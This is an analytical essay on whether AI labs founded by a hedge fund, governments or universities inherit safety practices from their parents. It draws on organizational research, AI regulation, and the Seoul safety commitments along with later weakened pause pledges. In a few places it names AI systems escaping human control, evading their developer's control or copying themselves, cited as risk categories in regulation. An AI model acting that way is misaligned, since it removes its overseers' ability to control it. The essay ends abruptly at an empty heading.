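# How parent-organization culture shapes safety practice at AI labs founded by finance, state and academic institutions

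## Labs founded outside the technology industry, and what they might inherit

An AI lab is an organization that trains its own AI models and studies how they behave. Most of the famous ones came out of the technology industry. Google and Meta run their own labs, and OpenAI and Anthropic make money by selling access to their models. But a hedge fund manager in Hangzhou started DeepSeek, the government of Abu Dhabi created the Technology Innovation Institute, and researchers at Tsinghua University in Beijing founded the company now called Z.ai. These founders came to AI with established habits for managing risk. Trading firms are used to guarding against models that lose money, and universities are used to ethics boards and peer review. If labs inherit such habits, knowing where a lab came from would help predict how carefully it tests a model, or what it does when a model causes harm.

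A lab's parent organization is the institution that founded it and supplied its first money, staff and routines. The parent does not have to own the lab today, and for several labs, more than one institution could be called the parent.

The models in question are mostly large language models, which are trained on enormous amounts of text and computer code and can produce both. A frontier model is one of the most advanced at a given time. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, note that people who worry about catastrophic risks from AI, such as help with making pathogens or a loss of human control, usually have frontier models in mind. Some labs keep their models on their own servers and sell access. Others release open weights, publishing the model's parameters (the billions of numbers set by training) for anyone to download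 and run. The decision to release open weights matters a great deal because a lab can repair or withdraw a model on its own servers but cannot recall weights that others have copied.

### Finance, state and university

Different kinds of financial institutions work under quite different rules. Bank supervisors expect the models a bank relies on to be checked by people who didn't build them. A hedge fund pools money from wealthy clients and institutions and invests it with far fewer restrictions. DeepSeek's parent, High-Flyer, is a quant hedge fund, which means it trades using statistical models and automated orders. Its background in finance therefore doesn't imply that DeepSeek inherited bank-style model checks.

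Liang Wenfeng, an engineering graduate of Zhejiang University, co-founded High-Flyer in 2015. *Meet the hedge fund manager who founded DeepSeek* (Ma, 2025) reports that he began buying thousands of Nvidia processors in 2021, which acquaintances took to be an odd hobby. According to Caixin's *How China’s Quant Funds Became AI Incubators* (2025), he turned the fund's AI team into a separate company in May 2023. *Who Owns DeepSeek, The Chinese AI Company?* (Griessel, 2026) states that he paid for it out of trading profits, and that DeepSeek later used a cluster of chips High-Flyer had stockpiled before the American export controls of 2022. The fund could afford this, with assets that Hedgeweek's *High-Flyer posts 57% gain as China’s quant hedge funds outperform* (2026) put at more than 70 billion yuan. In *从梁文锋到王琛*, a column on the big Chinese quant funds, 徐 estimates that assets may have neared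 140 billion yuan by July 2026, and writes that Liang entered the field on the base of the fund's capital, talent and computing. DeepSeek has recruited newer staff from top Chinese universities, at salaries that match those of the large technology companies.

Whether other funds have done the same depends on what counts as a lab. Shen and Ranganathan's *After DeepSeek, Chinese fund managers beat High-Flyer’s path to AI* describes an AI arms race among Chinese asset managers, but a fund that buys better trading tools has not founded a lab. Caixin more usefully distinguishes pre-training (building a language model from raw data, at great expense) from post-training (adapting an existing model). Most of the funds it discusses stick to the cheaper post-training. Renaissance Era, for example, works with research institutions on biomedicine, and Baiont Quant builds tools for local businesses. Hedgeweek's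 *Baiont Quant founder builds operating system for AI agents* reports that Baiont's founder has since moved on to that project, which is ambitious but is not a general model.

The exception is Ubiquant, another of the largest Chinese quant funds. Its founding team set up IQuest Research, according to Aliyun's *九坤量化开源IQuest-Coder-V1,代码大模型进入“流式”训练时代*, a developer article on the lab's first code-writing models, which came out on 1 January 2026. In late September, IQuest released the weights of IQuest-Q1, a model of about 320 billion parameters, as 新智元's *刚刚，320B中国开源黑马杀出！模型自己抓Bug，凶手是一个空格* (2026) reports. The model is still strongest at code, but 量子位's *精准揪出RL训练数据Bug，Prompt直出小游戏，IQuest-Q1夯爆了* (2026), an enthusiastic review, also lists office work and cybersecurity among its benchmarks and describes it solving equations of motion. So DeepSeek is no longer the only lab of its kind. However, a fund's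 founders can start a lab without the fund itself doing so, and the review covers the IQuest team's recent research without mentioning Ubiquant.

Governments have founded labs more directly. Abu Dhabi's government, through its Advanced Technology Research Council, set up the Technology Innovation Institute (TII) in 2020 and funds it. TII recruits researchers from around the world and is best known for its Falcon models, which it began releasing with open weights in 2023. Shanghai AI Laboratory opened in 2020 with the city government's backing. Its first director, Tang Xiao'ou, was a Hong Kong professor who had co-founded the AI company SenseTime. The science ministry and the Beijing city government have supported the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), founded in 2018, and many of its researchers come from Peking University and Tsinghua. Both Chinese institutes build models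 and run safety evaluations, though Singer and colleagues find the quality of those evaluations sometimes unclear.

Z.ai is the largest lab in the academic family. Members of a Tsinghua research group in knowledge engineering founded it in 2019 as a spin-off called Zhipu. Apertus is an open-weights model from a public project rather than a company. Two Swiss federal universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, built it with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre, using public money and university researchers, and released it in September 2025. Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI), a graduate university in Abu Dhabi, opened an Institute of Foundation Models in 2025 to train its own large models.

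Few of these labs have only one parent. The government of Abu Dhabi founded MBZUAI, so its institute is academic in form but backed by the state, and the Swiss universities are largely federally funded too. Tang Jie, a Tsinghua professor and a founder of Zhipu, also led the development of BAAI's early Wu Dao models, so he had an early role in both a "state" lab and an "academic" one. Tsinghua itself is close to government. Singer and colleagues describe Chinese academics as main channels for policy ideas, and often as advisers to senior party leaders. Z.ai also no longer looks much like a university project. Its market value was $95 billion in June 2026, according to Jiang (2026), *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry*.

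DeepSeek, which a hedge fund paid for, now also has the state and a technology company among its backers. In June 2026 it raised about 50 billion yuan in its first round open to outside investors, with Liang himself putting in some 20 billion. The other investors included Tencent, the Chinese internet company. According to DoNews' *DeepSeek融资500亿*, the only outside investor to receive votes or a board seat was a national AI investment fund. News of a second round came in October. *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split* (Peng, 2026) put it at no less than $12 billion, while noting that reports differed. Griessel gives about $15 billion and describes 27% of it as state-owned, including some $150 million from the national fund. That last sum is close to the one billion yuan that DoNews reports the same fund investing in June, and may be the same money. DeepSeek still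 belongs in the finance family here, because the question concerns what a lab got from its founder, and later shareholders don't change that.

### Risk culture, policy and practice

Risk culture means the shared habits and incentives that determine how people in an organization notice, report and act on risk. It shows in small things, such as whether a junior researcher tells anyone about a worrying test result, and whether doing so costs them a bonus.

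The phrase "safety culture" spread after the Chernobyl accident of 1986, and people in nuclear power and aviation use it for habits that put preventing accidents ahead of output. Banks and their supervisors prefer the term "risk culture". A trading desk earns money by taking risks, so a good risk culture there means taking chosen risks in known amounts and stopping in time. When it fails, the losses fall first on the firm and its clients. But a language model that helps someone break into a hospital's computers harms people who never dealt with the lab. A lab with a financial parent could therefore inherit excellent discipline about its own losses but very little concern for harm to others.

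Neither kind of culture is the same as a written policy. An AI lab's main written policy is its safety framework, a published document that sets out which risks the lab tests for and what it will do at given levels of risk. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, thirteen developers promised to publish one, joining Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which already had. The thirteen included TII, a government institute, and Zhipu, a university spin-off, as well as Amazon, Microsoft and Samsung (Campos, Papadatos et al., 2025, *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*). Because they all made the same promise, it is weak evidence of what each took from its parent.

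The documents also leave a lot open. Campos and colleagues compare existing frameworks with risk management in older industries and find that the frameworks lack a well-defined risk tolerance, meaning a level of risk that the developer undertakes not to exceed. The American aviation regulator sets this level at less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Campos and colleagues argue that AI developers set theirs implicitly, through the protections they choose, and that outsiders mostly cannot tell what it is. Somebody still has to decide what is safe enough, and a lab's culture can influence that decision.

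Outsiders can see a lab's safety practice, meaning what it does about harm from its models in testing, release decisions, disclosure, oversight and incident response. Practice is better evidence of culture than policy is, but it is still indirect, since a lab may test thoroughly because a large customer insists on it. Founders' descriptions of their own culture are also limited evidence. Liang told an interviewer in 2024 that DeepSeek works from the bottom up, without fixed roles or a rigid hierarchy, and that anyone with a good idea can use its computing clusters. His account helps explain how projects start at DeepSeek but not who could stop a release, which in an organization like that could be anyone or nobody.

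### What would count as inheritance

High-Flyer gave DeepSeek money, chips and people, but that doesn't show that it passed on a way of handling risk. A resemblance between lab and parent wouldn't show it either, since two organizations can develop the same habit separately. A convincing case needs a practice that meets three conditions. It can be traced to the parent through a person who moved, a rule that someone copied or a reporting line that stayed in place. It survives a change in the pressures on the lab, such as new investors, a new law or a stronger competitor. And similar labs with other kinds of parent lack it.

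Suppose a quant fund requires a separate team, with no share in a trading strategy's profits, to approve the strategy before it goes live. The fund founds an AI lab, and the head of that team moves there and writes the same rule for model releases. Five years later, she has retired and outside investors are pressing for faster launches, but the lab's separate team still sometimes delays a release. University-founded labs of about the same size in the same country leave release decisions to the people who built the model. The lab's rule would count as inherited because we know who brought it from the fund, it has survived her retirement and pressure from investors, and comparable labs don't have it.

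Suppose a ministry that has always screened its own publications founds a lab, and the lab screens every model for politically forbidden answers before release. A national law requires the same screening of all developers, and private labs do it too. When parliament repeals the law, the ministry's lab drops the screening within a month. The practice was traceable to the ministry, at least on the surface, but it was neither lasting nor distinctive, so the law explains it better than the parent does.

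Real practices can also seem inherited from a parent organization when they have a more general cause. The *IQuest-Coder-V1 Technical Report* (2026), by the IQuest Coder Team, describes repeating computations during training to catch hardware faults that raise no error message. Engineers at Google, which has no hedge fund parent, described a similar replay method for their Gemini models in 2023. Anyone who trains models on thousands of chips runs into faulty chips, so the method need not reflect a quant trader's fear of silent mistakes.

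The test is strict and will miss some true inheritance. If a lab takes a good habit from its parent and its rivals then copy it, the habit is no longer distinctive, even though it came from the parent. It is even harder to trace a missing practice to a parent. A lab that publishes no safety framework may have learned secrecy from a parent that hid its trading strategies, or may not have got round to writing one, and there is no retired head of validation to link the absence to the parent. The labs also have short histories. DeepSeek was three years old when it took outside money, and Liang kept control, so the pressures on it have changed less than the size of the sums suggests.

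### Three explanations

One view is that a lab keeps habits from its founding institution long after that institution has stopped supplying money and staff, an effect organization researchers call imprinting. A rival view is that law and competition matter more, and make labs under the same rules and pressures alike whatever their parents were. Researchers call this institutional isomorphism. A third view is that a lab's founders and resources shape it most, so what looks like the parent's culture is really the convictions of a few people and the money and chips they have.

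At DeepSeek, the parent fund's influence is hard to separate from the founder's. Liang co-founded the fund, started the lab, and was the largest investor in its first outside round. Jiang, citing a source, reports that Liang told investors DeepSeek had no interest in anything except making its models more intelligent. If DeepSeek pays little attention to some risk, that could reflect the fund's habits or Liang's own priorities, and while he runs the lab we would expect much the same behaviour from either. The evidence for choosing among the three views is indirect. It comes from research on other kinds of organization, the record of banks and trading firms, and comparisons among a handful of labs that also differ in country, size and age.

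## The case that founding culture persists

On the inheritance view, founders in a hurry do what they already know, even if nobody at the new lab admires the old employer or sets out to copy it. In the first few weeks someone has to decide who can start an expensive training run, who hears about a worrying test result and what the lab tells outsiders. A founder who has spent years at a trading firm has habits for all of these decisions, and working out better ones would take time away from building the model.

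In steps, the argument goes:

1. Founders copy the routines they know.
2. They choose early employees who fit those routines.
3. The routines outlive the reasons for them.
4. Handling risk is largely a matter of routine.
5. So a lab's handling of risk carries its parent's mark, even after the parent's money and staff have gone.

The conclusion depends on the step about risk, which is easy to overlook. A lab could adopt its parent's pay scheme and hiring habits and still have to work out for itself what to do about a model that helps people make weapons.

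### What imprinting means

Biologists first used the word "imprinting" for the way a newly hatched gosling follows whatever moving thing it sees. The sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe applied a similar idea to organizations in 1965, in an essay later reissued as *Social structure and the founding of organizations*. He argued that types of organization keep features of the period in which they first appeared, and gave three possible reasons. The old structure may still be the most efficient, people with a stake in it may defend it, or the organization may face too little competition to force it to change. If a structure lasts because it still works best, though, we learn little about culture from its survival.

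Christopher Marquis and András Tilcsik made the idea more precise in a 2013 review. In their account, an organization goes through a short sensitive period when it is unusually open to outside influence. It takes on traits that reflect its surroundings during that period and keeps them when the surroundings change. Founding is the obvious sensitive period, but they allow for others during later major transitions. An imprint can therefore wear off gradually, or a later transition can lay new habits over the old ones.

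This makes the theory more realistic but also harder to refute. Its proponents can call any habit that lasts an imprint and attribute the loss of any other habit to a new sensitive period. DeepSeek's first round of outside investment could be used to explain away a lost habit in this way. The only safeguard is to specify in advance which events count as transitions and what should survive them.

### Founders and their blueprints

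The best-known evidence about founders comes from the Stanford Project on Emerging Companies. In *The Road Taken*, Baron, Burton and Hannan studied 100 technology firms in the San Francisco Bay Area, all less than ten years old, and interviewed founders about how they had meant to run them. The founders had "blueprints" for employment, which differed in what was meant to tie people to the firm, how managers would coordinate and control the work, and what the firm looked for in new employees. According to course slides on MIT OpenCourseWare, the researchers visited 100 firms in 1994, added 75 in 1995, and returned to both groups about two years later. They deliberately oversampled larger and younger firms.

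According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Commitment Counts*, the project followed 167 firms and sorted their founders' ideas into five blueprints. In a "commitment" firm, people stay because they feel attached to the group, and managers hire people who fit in. A "star" firm hires the most promising people, gives them interesting problems and mostly leaves them alone. An "engineering" firm relies on specific skills and peer pressure, a "bureaucracy" on formal rules, and an "autocracy" on pay and close supervision.

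The blueprint includes whom to hire, so the project supports the claim that founders pick early employees to suit a model they already have in mind. Burton, one of the project's leaders, argues that recruiting the right people and organizing them well may matter as much to a new venture's success as its strategy. Liang's description of DeepSeek, with its loose roles and recruits from top universities, sounds a lot like the star blueprint, but so do many Silicon Valley firms with no connection to a hedge fund.

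The blueprints also had lasting effects. In a 1999 paper on the same project, Baron, Hannan and Burton found that, as firms grew, those whose founders began with a bureaucratic model had more managers and administrators than otherwise similar firms. The difference was greatest in comparison with firms that began with a commitment model. AcaWiki's *Building the iron cage* summarizes the paper as a case for strong path dependence.

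Hsu, Baron and colleagues report in *When (Organizational) Change Hurts* that firms that changed their founder's blueprint were three times as likely to fail as firms that kept it. This ratio does not measure the effect of the change itself, because the firms that changed may already have been in trouble and may have failed for that reason. In a 2007 article from Stanford Graduate School of Business, Hannan explains that investors sometimes pushed firms towards tighter control, particularly when money was short.

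If changing the founding blueprint often causes firms to fail, most of the old firms left to study will be ones that never changed, and founding habits will look more durable than they are. A lab with a rich parent can probably survive a reorganization that an ordinary start-up would not, so we should expect less persistence among such labs.

None of this research measured how the firms handled risk. It also starts from the founder's blueprint, without establishing whether that blueprint came from a previous employer, a book or personal preference.

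### Banks that did badly twice

Research on banks offers evidence about risk-taking in particular. In August 1998 Russia defaulted on its debt, investors moved to safe assets, and the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management lost 44% of its capital in a month. *This Time Is the Same* (Fahlenbrach, Prilmeier and Stulz, 2011) examines whether banks' performance in that crisis predicted how they did in the one that began in 2007. A bad experience in 1998 could have made banks more careful. Lehman Brothers' chief executive said in March 2008 that his firm had learned a lot that year, but the firm went bankrupt in September 2008.

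The researchers compared the share returns of 347 American banks from the start of August 1998 to each bank's lowest point that year with their returns from July 2007 to December 2008. For every percentage point a bank's shares lost in the earlier crisis, they lost about two-thirds of a point more, on an annual basis, in the later one. After adjustment for size, debt and several other characteristics, a typical difference in 1998 returns (one standard deviation, or 12.5 points) went with a difference of 6.1 points in the later crisis. The equivalent figure for leverage, meaning how much a bank relies on borrowed money, was 7.0 points. Poor performance in 1998 also predicted failure. By the end of 2009, 26 of the banks (7.5%) had failed, and a 1998 return one standard deviation lower went with a chance of failure five percentage points higher.

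Two further checks make a coincidence less likely. Returns over a similar stretch of 1997, when there was no comparable crisis, didn't predict how banks did ten years later. The 1998 losses also didn't predict returns in the calm period from July 2005 to December 2006, so whatever had persisted at these banks showed up only under stress. At 43% of the banks, the same chief executive was in charge in both 1998 and 2006. Fahlenbrach and colleagues found no sign that the pattern was different at those banks, which counts against explaining it by one person's taste for risk.

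Still, the effect is weaker than the title suggests. It came almost entirely from the worst-performing fifth of banks in 1998 and did not appear among the smaller half of the banks in the sample. Fifty-one banks were in the bottom third in both crises, compared with about 39 if performance in the two had been unrelated. More than half of the banks in the bottom third in 1998 were not there the next time, so predictions of how a particular bank would do based on its history would often have been wrong.

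It is also unclear whether culture is what lasted. The 51 banks had grown faster than others before each crisis, had about 30% more leverage, and relied more on short-term borrowing, which lenders can refuse to renew in a crisis. In 2006 such borrowing made up 18% of their liabilities, compared with 8.5% at other banks. Relying on it makes a bank fragile even if its risk managers are careful. Yet adjusting for short-term funding left the main result unchanged, and adjusting for growth reduced it by only a quarter, so something else also persisted. The preferred explanation in the 2011 paper was the "business model hypothesis", but the abstract of the published version, *This Time Is the Same* (2012), allows for a lasting risk culture, a lasting business model or both.

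The same confusion could easily arise with AI labs. Suppose a lab gives away its models' weights because it has no cloud business to protect. It will probably keep doing so as long as that is true, and an observer could mistake this commercial decision for a lasting indifference to misuse.

### From one firm to another

One objection is that persistence within a firm doesn't show that anything passes to a new one. A bank in 2007 was the same organization as in 1998, with many of the same contracts, computers and staff, while DeepSeek and High-Flyer are different organizations.

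Researchers who study spin-offs have a reply to this, and the most relevant evidence comes from law firms. Damon Phillips (2005), in *Organizational Genealogies and the Persistence of Gender Inequality*, used fifty years of legal directories to trace where the founders of Silicon Valley law firms had worked before. Lawyers from other local firms had founded 134 of the 421 firms in his sample. He wanted to know whether a new firm's likelihood of promoting a woman to partner, meaning a co-owner, depended on the parent firm's record.

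New law firms were more likely to promote a woman if their parent firms had had women partners for much of their history, and less likely if the parents had long employed women only as associates, the salaried junior lawyers. Firms whose parents had employed no women lawyers at all looked no different from firms without a local parent. An argument about inheritance needs this kind of comparison because it shows what happens when the supposed inheritance is missing.

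Phillips also separated the parent firm's record from the founder's own experience. How many years a founder had worked alongside women partners made no detectable difference in the main sample, though it seemed to matter where all the founders were men. The parent firm's history mattered even when it included years before the founder arrived. Phillips infers that founders carried routines with them, often without knowing what the routines did. For example, a founder might copy a generous parental leave policy in good faith, along with the old firm's habit of passing over anyone who used it.

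Some lawyers may have chosen firms that suited them and later founded similar ones. Phillips adjusted for this by including the share of women at the parent when the founder joined. That share predicted later promotions, so there was some self-selection, but the effect of the parent's history remained. Likewise, if cautious people join cautious institutions and then found cautious AI labs, the parent helps predict the lab's behaviour without causing it.

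The exact size of any effect deserves little weight, because only 18 of the 134 firms with local parents had a woman partner by 1996, and the fullest models use about thirty variables to explain those 18 cases. Phillips also never observed a routine moving from one firm to another. He inferred it from the outcomes, with some support from the finding that women partners in the parent's past mattered more when the new firm had a ratio of associates to partners similar to its parent's.

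*A Genealogical Approach to Organizational Life Chances* (Phillips, 2002), an earlier and larger study, followed 513 law firms from 1946 to 1996, 137 of which had founders from other local firms (their "parents"). Having such founders lowered a new firm's risk of failure, though reliably only in its first six years. But firms whose parents had recently failed were about twice as likely to fail in a given year. Phillips concludes that founders may transfer routines whether or not they are useful, which is close to the claim that routines persist after the reasons for them are gone. However, lost clients or a damaged reputation could explain some of the higher failure rate.

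The founder's position at the parent also seems to matter. In the 2005 study, the parent's history had roughly three times as much influence on former associates as on former partners. Associates had seen only one way of running a firm, while partners often left because they disagreed with how the parent was run. One partner at Wilson Sonsini, the leading firm in the area, helped start the Venture Law Group partly to escape Wilson Sonsini's rules on promotion and profit-sharing. Yet in the 2002 study, firms founded by the most senior partners resembled their parents most closely, both in their areas of practice and in their ratio of associates to partners. The two results are hard to reconcile, which makes Liang a difficult case. He was as senior as anyone at High-Flyer, but he had no need to rebel against the fund, whose money he used to start the lab.

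Firms may also inherit more from the generation just before them than from earlier ones. *Imprinting through inheritance*, a study of how readily firms give rise to new ones, reports that conditions in the founding era directly affected only the first generation, and that each later generation resembled the one before it. Phillips likewise found that a parent's recent history had more influence than its distant past. For a lab, then, the most relevant parent culture is the one its founders knew just before they left.

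### What this predicts for AI labs

A law firm founded by lawyers from another firm does the same work as its parent, under the same rules and for similar clients, whereas a language-model lab does very different work from a hedge fund or a ministry. Phillips expects his framework to be weaker when a new organization takes a different form from its parent. He also notes that technology, or the pressure to look legitimate that drives isomorphism, may dictate a new firm's routines. *Historicizing Imprinting* observes that founding traits sometimes survive a firm's entry into new industries, but in those cases the firm itself moves and brings its staff and rules with it.

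The inheritance view is most plausible for habits that don't depend on the product, such as how people earn bonuses, who can overrule whom, who hears bad news and how much outsiders learn. It is much less plausible for technical safety tests, since a trading firm has no routine for checking whether a chatbot will explain how to culture a pathogen. The bank study also suggests that a lab's origin will show most clearly under pressure. Labs with different parents might publish similar safety frameworks but behave differently after a serious incident or when a competitor launches first.

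A quant fund measures its gains and losses constantly, pays people for results and guards its strategies. If this culture persists in a lab the fund starts, the lab should catch failed training runs quickly, but test less for harm to outsiders and disclose less about its methods than similarly capable labs in the same country. If DeepSeek did thorough misuse testing before any law or large customer demanded it, that would count against the prediction. IQuest's release of its model weights already counts against the prediction about secrecy, at least in its simplest form. Someone could reply that the fund's secrecy shows up elsewhere in the lab, but they would need to say where.

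Because officials answer to their superiors, we should expect a state-founded lab to require release approval from someone outside the team that built the model, and to tell its sponsoring department about incidents well before the public learns of them. We should also expect it to show more concern about outputs that embarrass the government than the law requires of everyone. These practices don't amount to caution about physical harm, as NASA showed when it lost a second space shuttle after tolerating a known fault for years. The prediction fails if the Technology Innovation Institute or the Beijing Academy lets its developers approve releases, or if nearby private labs have the same approval rules.

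University habits are mostly about research. Ethics boards review studies before they begin, usually to protect participants, and peer reviewers check claims before publication. Neither has much to do with a product already used by millions of people. If these habits persist, university-founded labs should publish more than other labs about their data and test results, but be no better, and perhaps worse, at monitoring released models and responding to incidents. Apertus is a poor test of persistence because its parent universities still run it. Z.ai is a better test because it is now a large company with investors to satisfy. If it discloses no more than Chinese labs of similar size that began as ordinary start-ups, either its academic imprint has faded or it never had one.

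## The case that law and competition outweigh origin

In China, a hedge fund's lab and a university's lab must satisfy the same regulator before they offer a chatbot to the public. They want the same chips, recruit from the same few universities and lose customers to the same rivals. If law and competition matter most, these shared pressures should soon wear away the habits each lab got from its founder.

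Founders may bring habits with them, but in the strongest form of this argument, a habit lasts only if it is legal, affordable and acceptable to the people a lab depends on. Labs drop the other habits, and rivals can copy those that last. Labs with different parents should therefore end up alike if they work in the same country and market, and labs with similar parents should differ if their governments worry about different things.

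### How organizations come to resemble one another

The sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell set out the theory in *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983) to explain why organizations in an established field are so similar. They doubted that efficiency was the only reason. Competition does eliminate expensive ways of working, but organizations also adopt whatever the people around them regard as proper. The paper describes three mechanisms by which this happens.

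An organization faces coercive pressure from those it depends on, above all the state. A Chinese lab screens its chatbot's answers about politics because it could not legally launch the chatbot otherwise.

Mimetic pressure is the pull to copy others when nobody is sure what works. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first safety framework to tie safeguards to levels of dangerous capability, in September 2023. OpenAI followed with its own such framework that December, and Google DeepMind did the same in May 2024.

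Normative pressure comes from professions. People who trained in the same methods and move between employers share an idea of good work, so a researcher who tested models for knowledge of pathogens at one lab will expect the next lab to do it too. These shared standards can cross borders. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) notes that leading scientists from China and the West have signed joint statements calling for limits on AI.

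DiMaggio and Powell expected organizations to copy each other most when they understand their technology poorly and have ambiguous goals, which describes AI safety fairly well. But their theory is about looking legitimate, so it applies best to what outsiders can see. John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued in 1977 that organizations often adopt a respectable formal structure and then carry on as before, so labs with similar safety frameworks may still differ in practice.

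### What the law makes a lab worry about

Chinese AI regulation grew out of the control of information. The Carnegie Endowment traces the early rules to a fear that recommendation algorithms would replace official news with personalized content. In March 2022, a regulation set up a mandatory register of such algorithms, run by the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Rules on deepfakes in January 2023 required labels on AI-generated content. In July 2023, the government issued its Interim Measures on generative AI, which brought chatbots into the same system. Developers must register their algorithms and pass a security assessment if their services are open to the public and could sway public opinion. Since September 2025, further rules have required visible labels on AI-generated material and hidden ones in the file's metadata.

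"Security" in these assessments mostly means acceptable content. The technical standard that regulators issued in February 2024 lists 31 risks under five headings, none of which is about hacking or pathogens. The first heading is violations of "core socialist values", and the others include discrimination, commercial misconduct and infringement of people's rights. A developer needs at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the answers in a sample must be acceptable. It also needs 500 questions that the model should refuse and another 500 that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first set and no more than 5% of the second.

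Those risks appear mainly in guidance. The national AI safety governance framework, which the regulator updated to version 2.0 in September 2025, covers systems that escape human control or seek outside resources to copy themselves, as Chang and Hsiao report in *DeepSeek AI conducts undisclosed risk evaluation amid heightened Chinese regulatory scrutiny*. The framework imposes no penalties. Open weights have also faced lighter regulation than public chatbots. Webster (2026) points out in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that the rules are most developed for services hosted inside China, and that Beijing could have stopped companies from releasing weights but didn't.

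California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act address catastrophic risks, not chatbots' political opinions. SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and protects whistleblowers. It defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. Possible causes include a model helping with weapons of mass destruction or evading its developer's control. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), they will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California.

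The European Union's AI Act requires all developers of general-purpose models to document them and respect copyright. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 offers a standard way to comply, but developers who don't sign it must still meet the Act's requirements. For the most powerful models, the code lists four risks that a developer must assess and reduce: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Signatories also give regulators a safety framework and report serious incidents.

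A lab's compliance staff will spend their time on whatever the local regulator can punish. If a lab in China tests its models thoroughly for forbidden political content but hardly at all for help with pathogens, the law is enough to explain the difference, whatever kind of institution founded the lab.

The legal setting may also explain silence about risk. Chang and Hsiao cite Sarah Sun, director of the Singapore nonprofit AI Governance Exchange, who says American labs publish risk assessments partly to help them raise money, while Chinese companies keep quiet because regulators and investors are harder to win over when a model sounds risky. The same article relays a report that DeepSeek evaluated its models for frontier risks but never released the results. A trading firm's secrecy would produce the same behaviour, but Sun's explanation does not depend on it.

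However, AI companies have some influence over the laws that govern them. The first draft of China's generative AI rules, in April 2023, would have made developers guarantee the truth and accuracy of all training data and outputs, which was effectively impossible. Scholars published objections, Baidu and other companies lobbied quietly, and the final version was much softer. Companies have also influenced Western law. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, published by the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes company safety frameworks as a foundation for SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. Some practices that the law now requires of every large lab therefore began at a few labs. If those labs got them from their founders, origin has had an influence that a comparison of labs today would not show.

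### Promises without penalties

Sixteen developers signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at Seoul in May 2024: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu. They promised to publish a safety framework, to define the level at which a severe risk would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they couldn't keep the risk below that level. Zhipu was the only Chinese company to sign, although the organizers had approached others.

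That December, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Zhipu, Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent, signed a domestic counterpart, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments. Singer finds some identical wording in the two texts. In both, companies promise to attack their own models in search of severe threats ("red-teaming"), to be open about what the models can do and to make someone in the organization responsible for security. The Chinese text has more about data security and includes a line on open-source safeguards. Red lines are central to the Seoul text, and Singer suggests that Beijing may have found them too restrictive when it wanted AI to help the economy.

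The Chinese commitments are voluntary only in a qualified sense. The think tank that announced them belongs to the industry ministry, which also guides the industry alliance that led the work. Singer notes that recommendations and a pledge from the same alliance in 2019 and 2020 became the basis for binding rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. A company that signed in 2024 could reasonably have treated the commitments as early notice of future law.

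A hedge fund's lab, a university spin-off and several internet giants thus made the same promises within seven months of one another. Follow-through has been poor. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against large-scale risks, has outside experts grade AI companies for its *AI Safety Index*. The 2026 index found that Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) still had no published safety framework in mid-2026, although it had promised one at Seoul by February 2025. Alibaba and DeepSeek had none either. The institute attributed all three labs' ratings largely to Chinese regulation rather than to their own leadership. The three labs have quite different parents but had the same gap, as the law-and-competition view predicts.

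### Competition and the pledge to pause

Anthropic ought to be a hard case for this view. Former OpenAI employees founded it in 2021 largely out of concern about safety. The original version of its policy, as GovAI explains, set out levels of capability and the safeguards each one required. The best-known part was a promise to pause development and deployment if Anthropic couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level.

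Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, ended that commitment. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Firstpost reports that the company also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now has an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

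Other labs made similar changes. When OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025, it reserved the right to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. By the summer of 2026, the Future of Life Institute listed Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta among the companies that had weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally, and found that some had made the pledge depend on what competitors do. The four had little in common at the start. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, Google DeepMind grew out of a London start-up, Meta began as a social network, and Anthropic was founded by people who had left OpenAI.

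The same institute reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have since endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and that Google DeepMind's chief executive has said he would support a pause. Each attached the condition that well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, all stop at once on terms that others could verify. A lab that pauses alone loses ground to its rivals, so every lab might sincerely want a general pause and still refuse to go first.

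Most of this evidence about motives comes from the companies, and it is more comfortable for them to cite competition than a desire for revenue. Still, Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writes that an account based on competitive pressure leaves a lot out but doesn't seem wrong. He also reports that critics ask why anyone else should make the commitment if Anthropic can't. When one lab drops a safeguard, the next lab can more easily defend doing the same, so dropping safeguards can spread between labs just as adopting them does.

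### Chinese labs in the autumn of 2026

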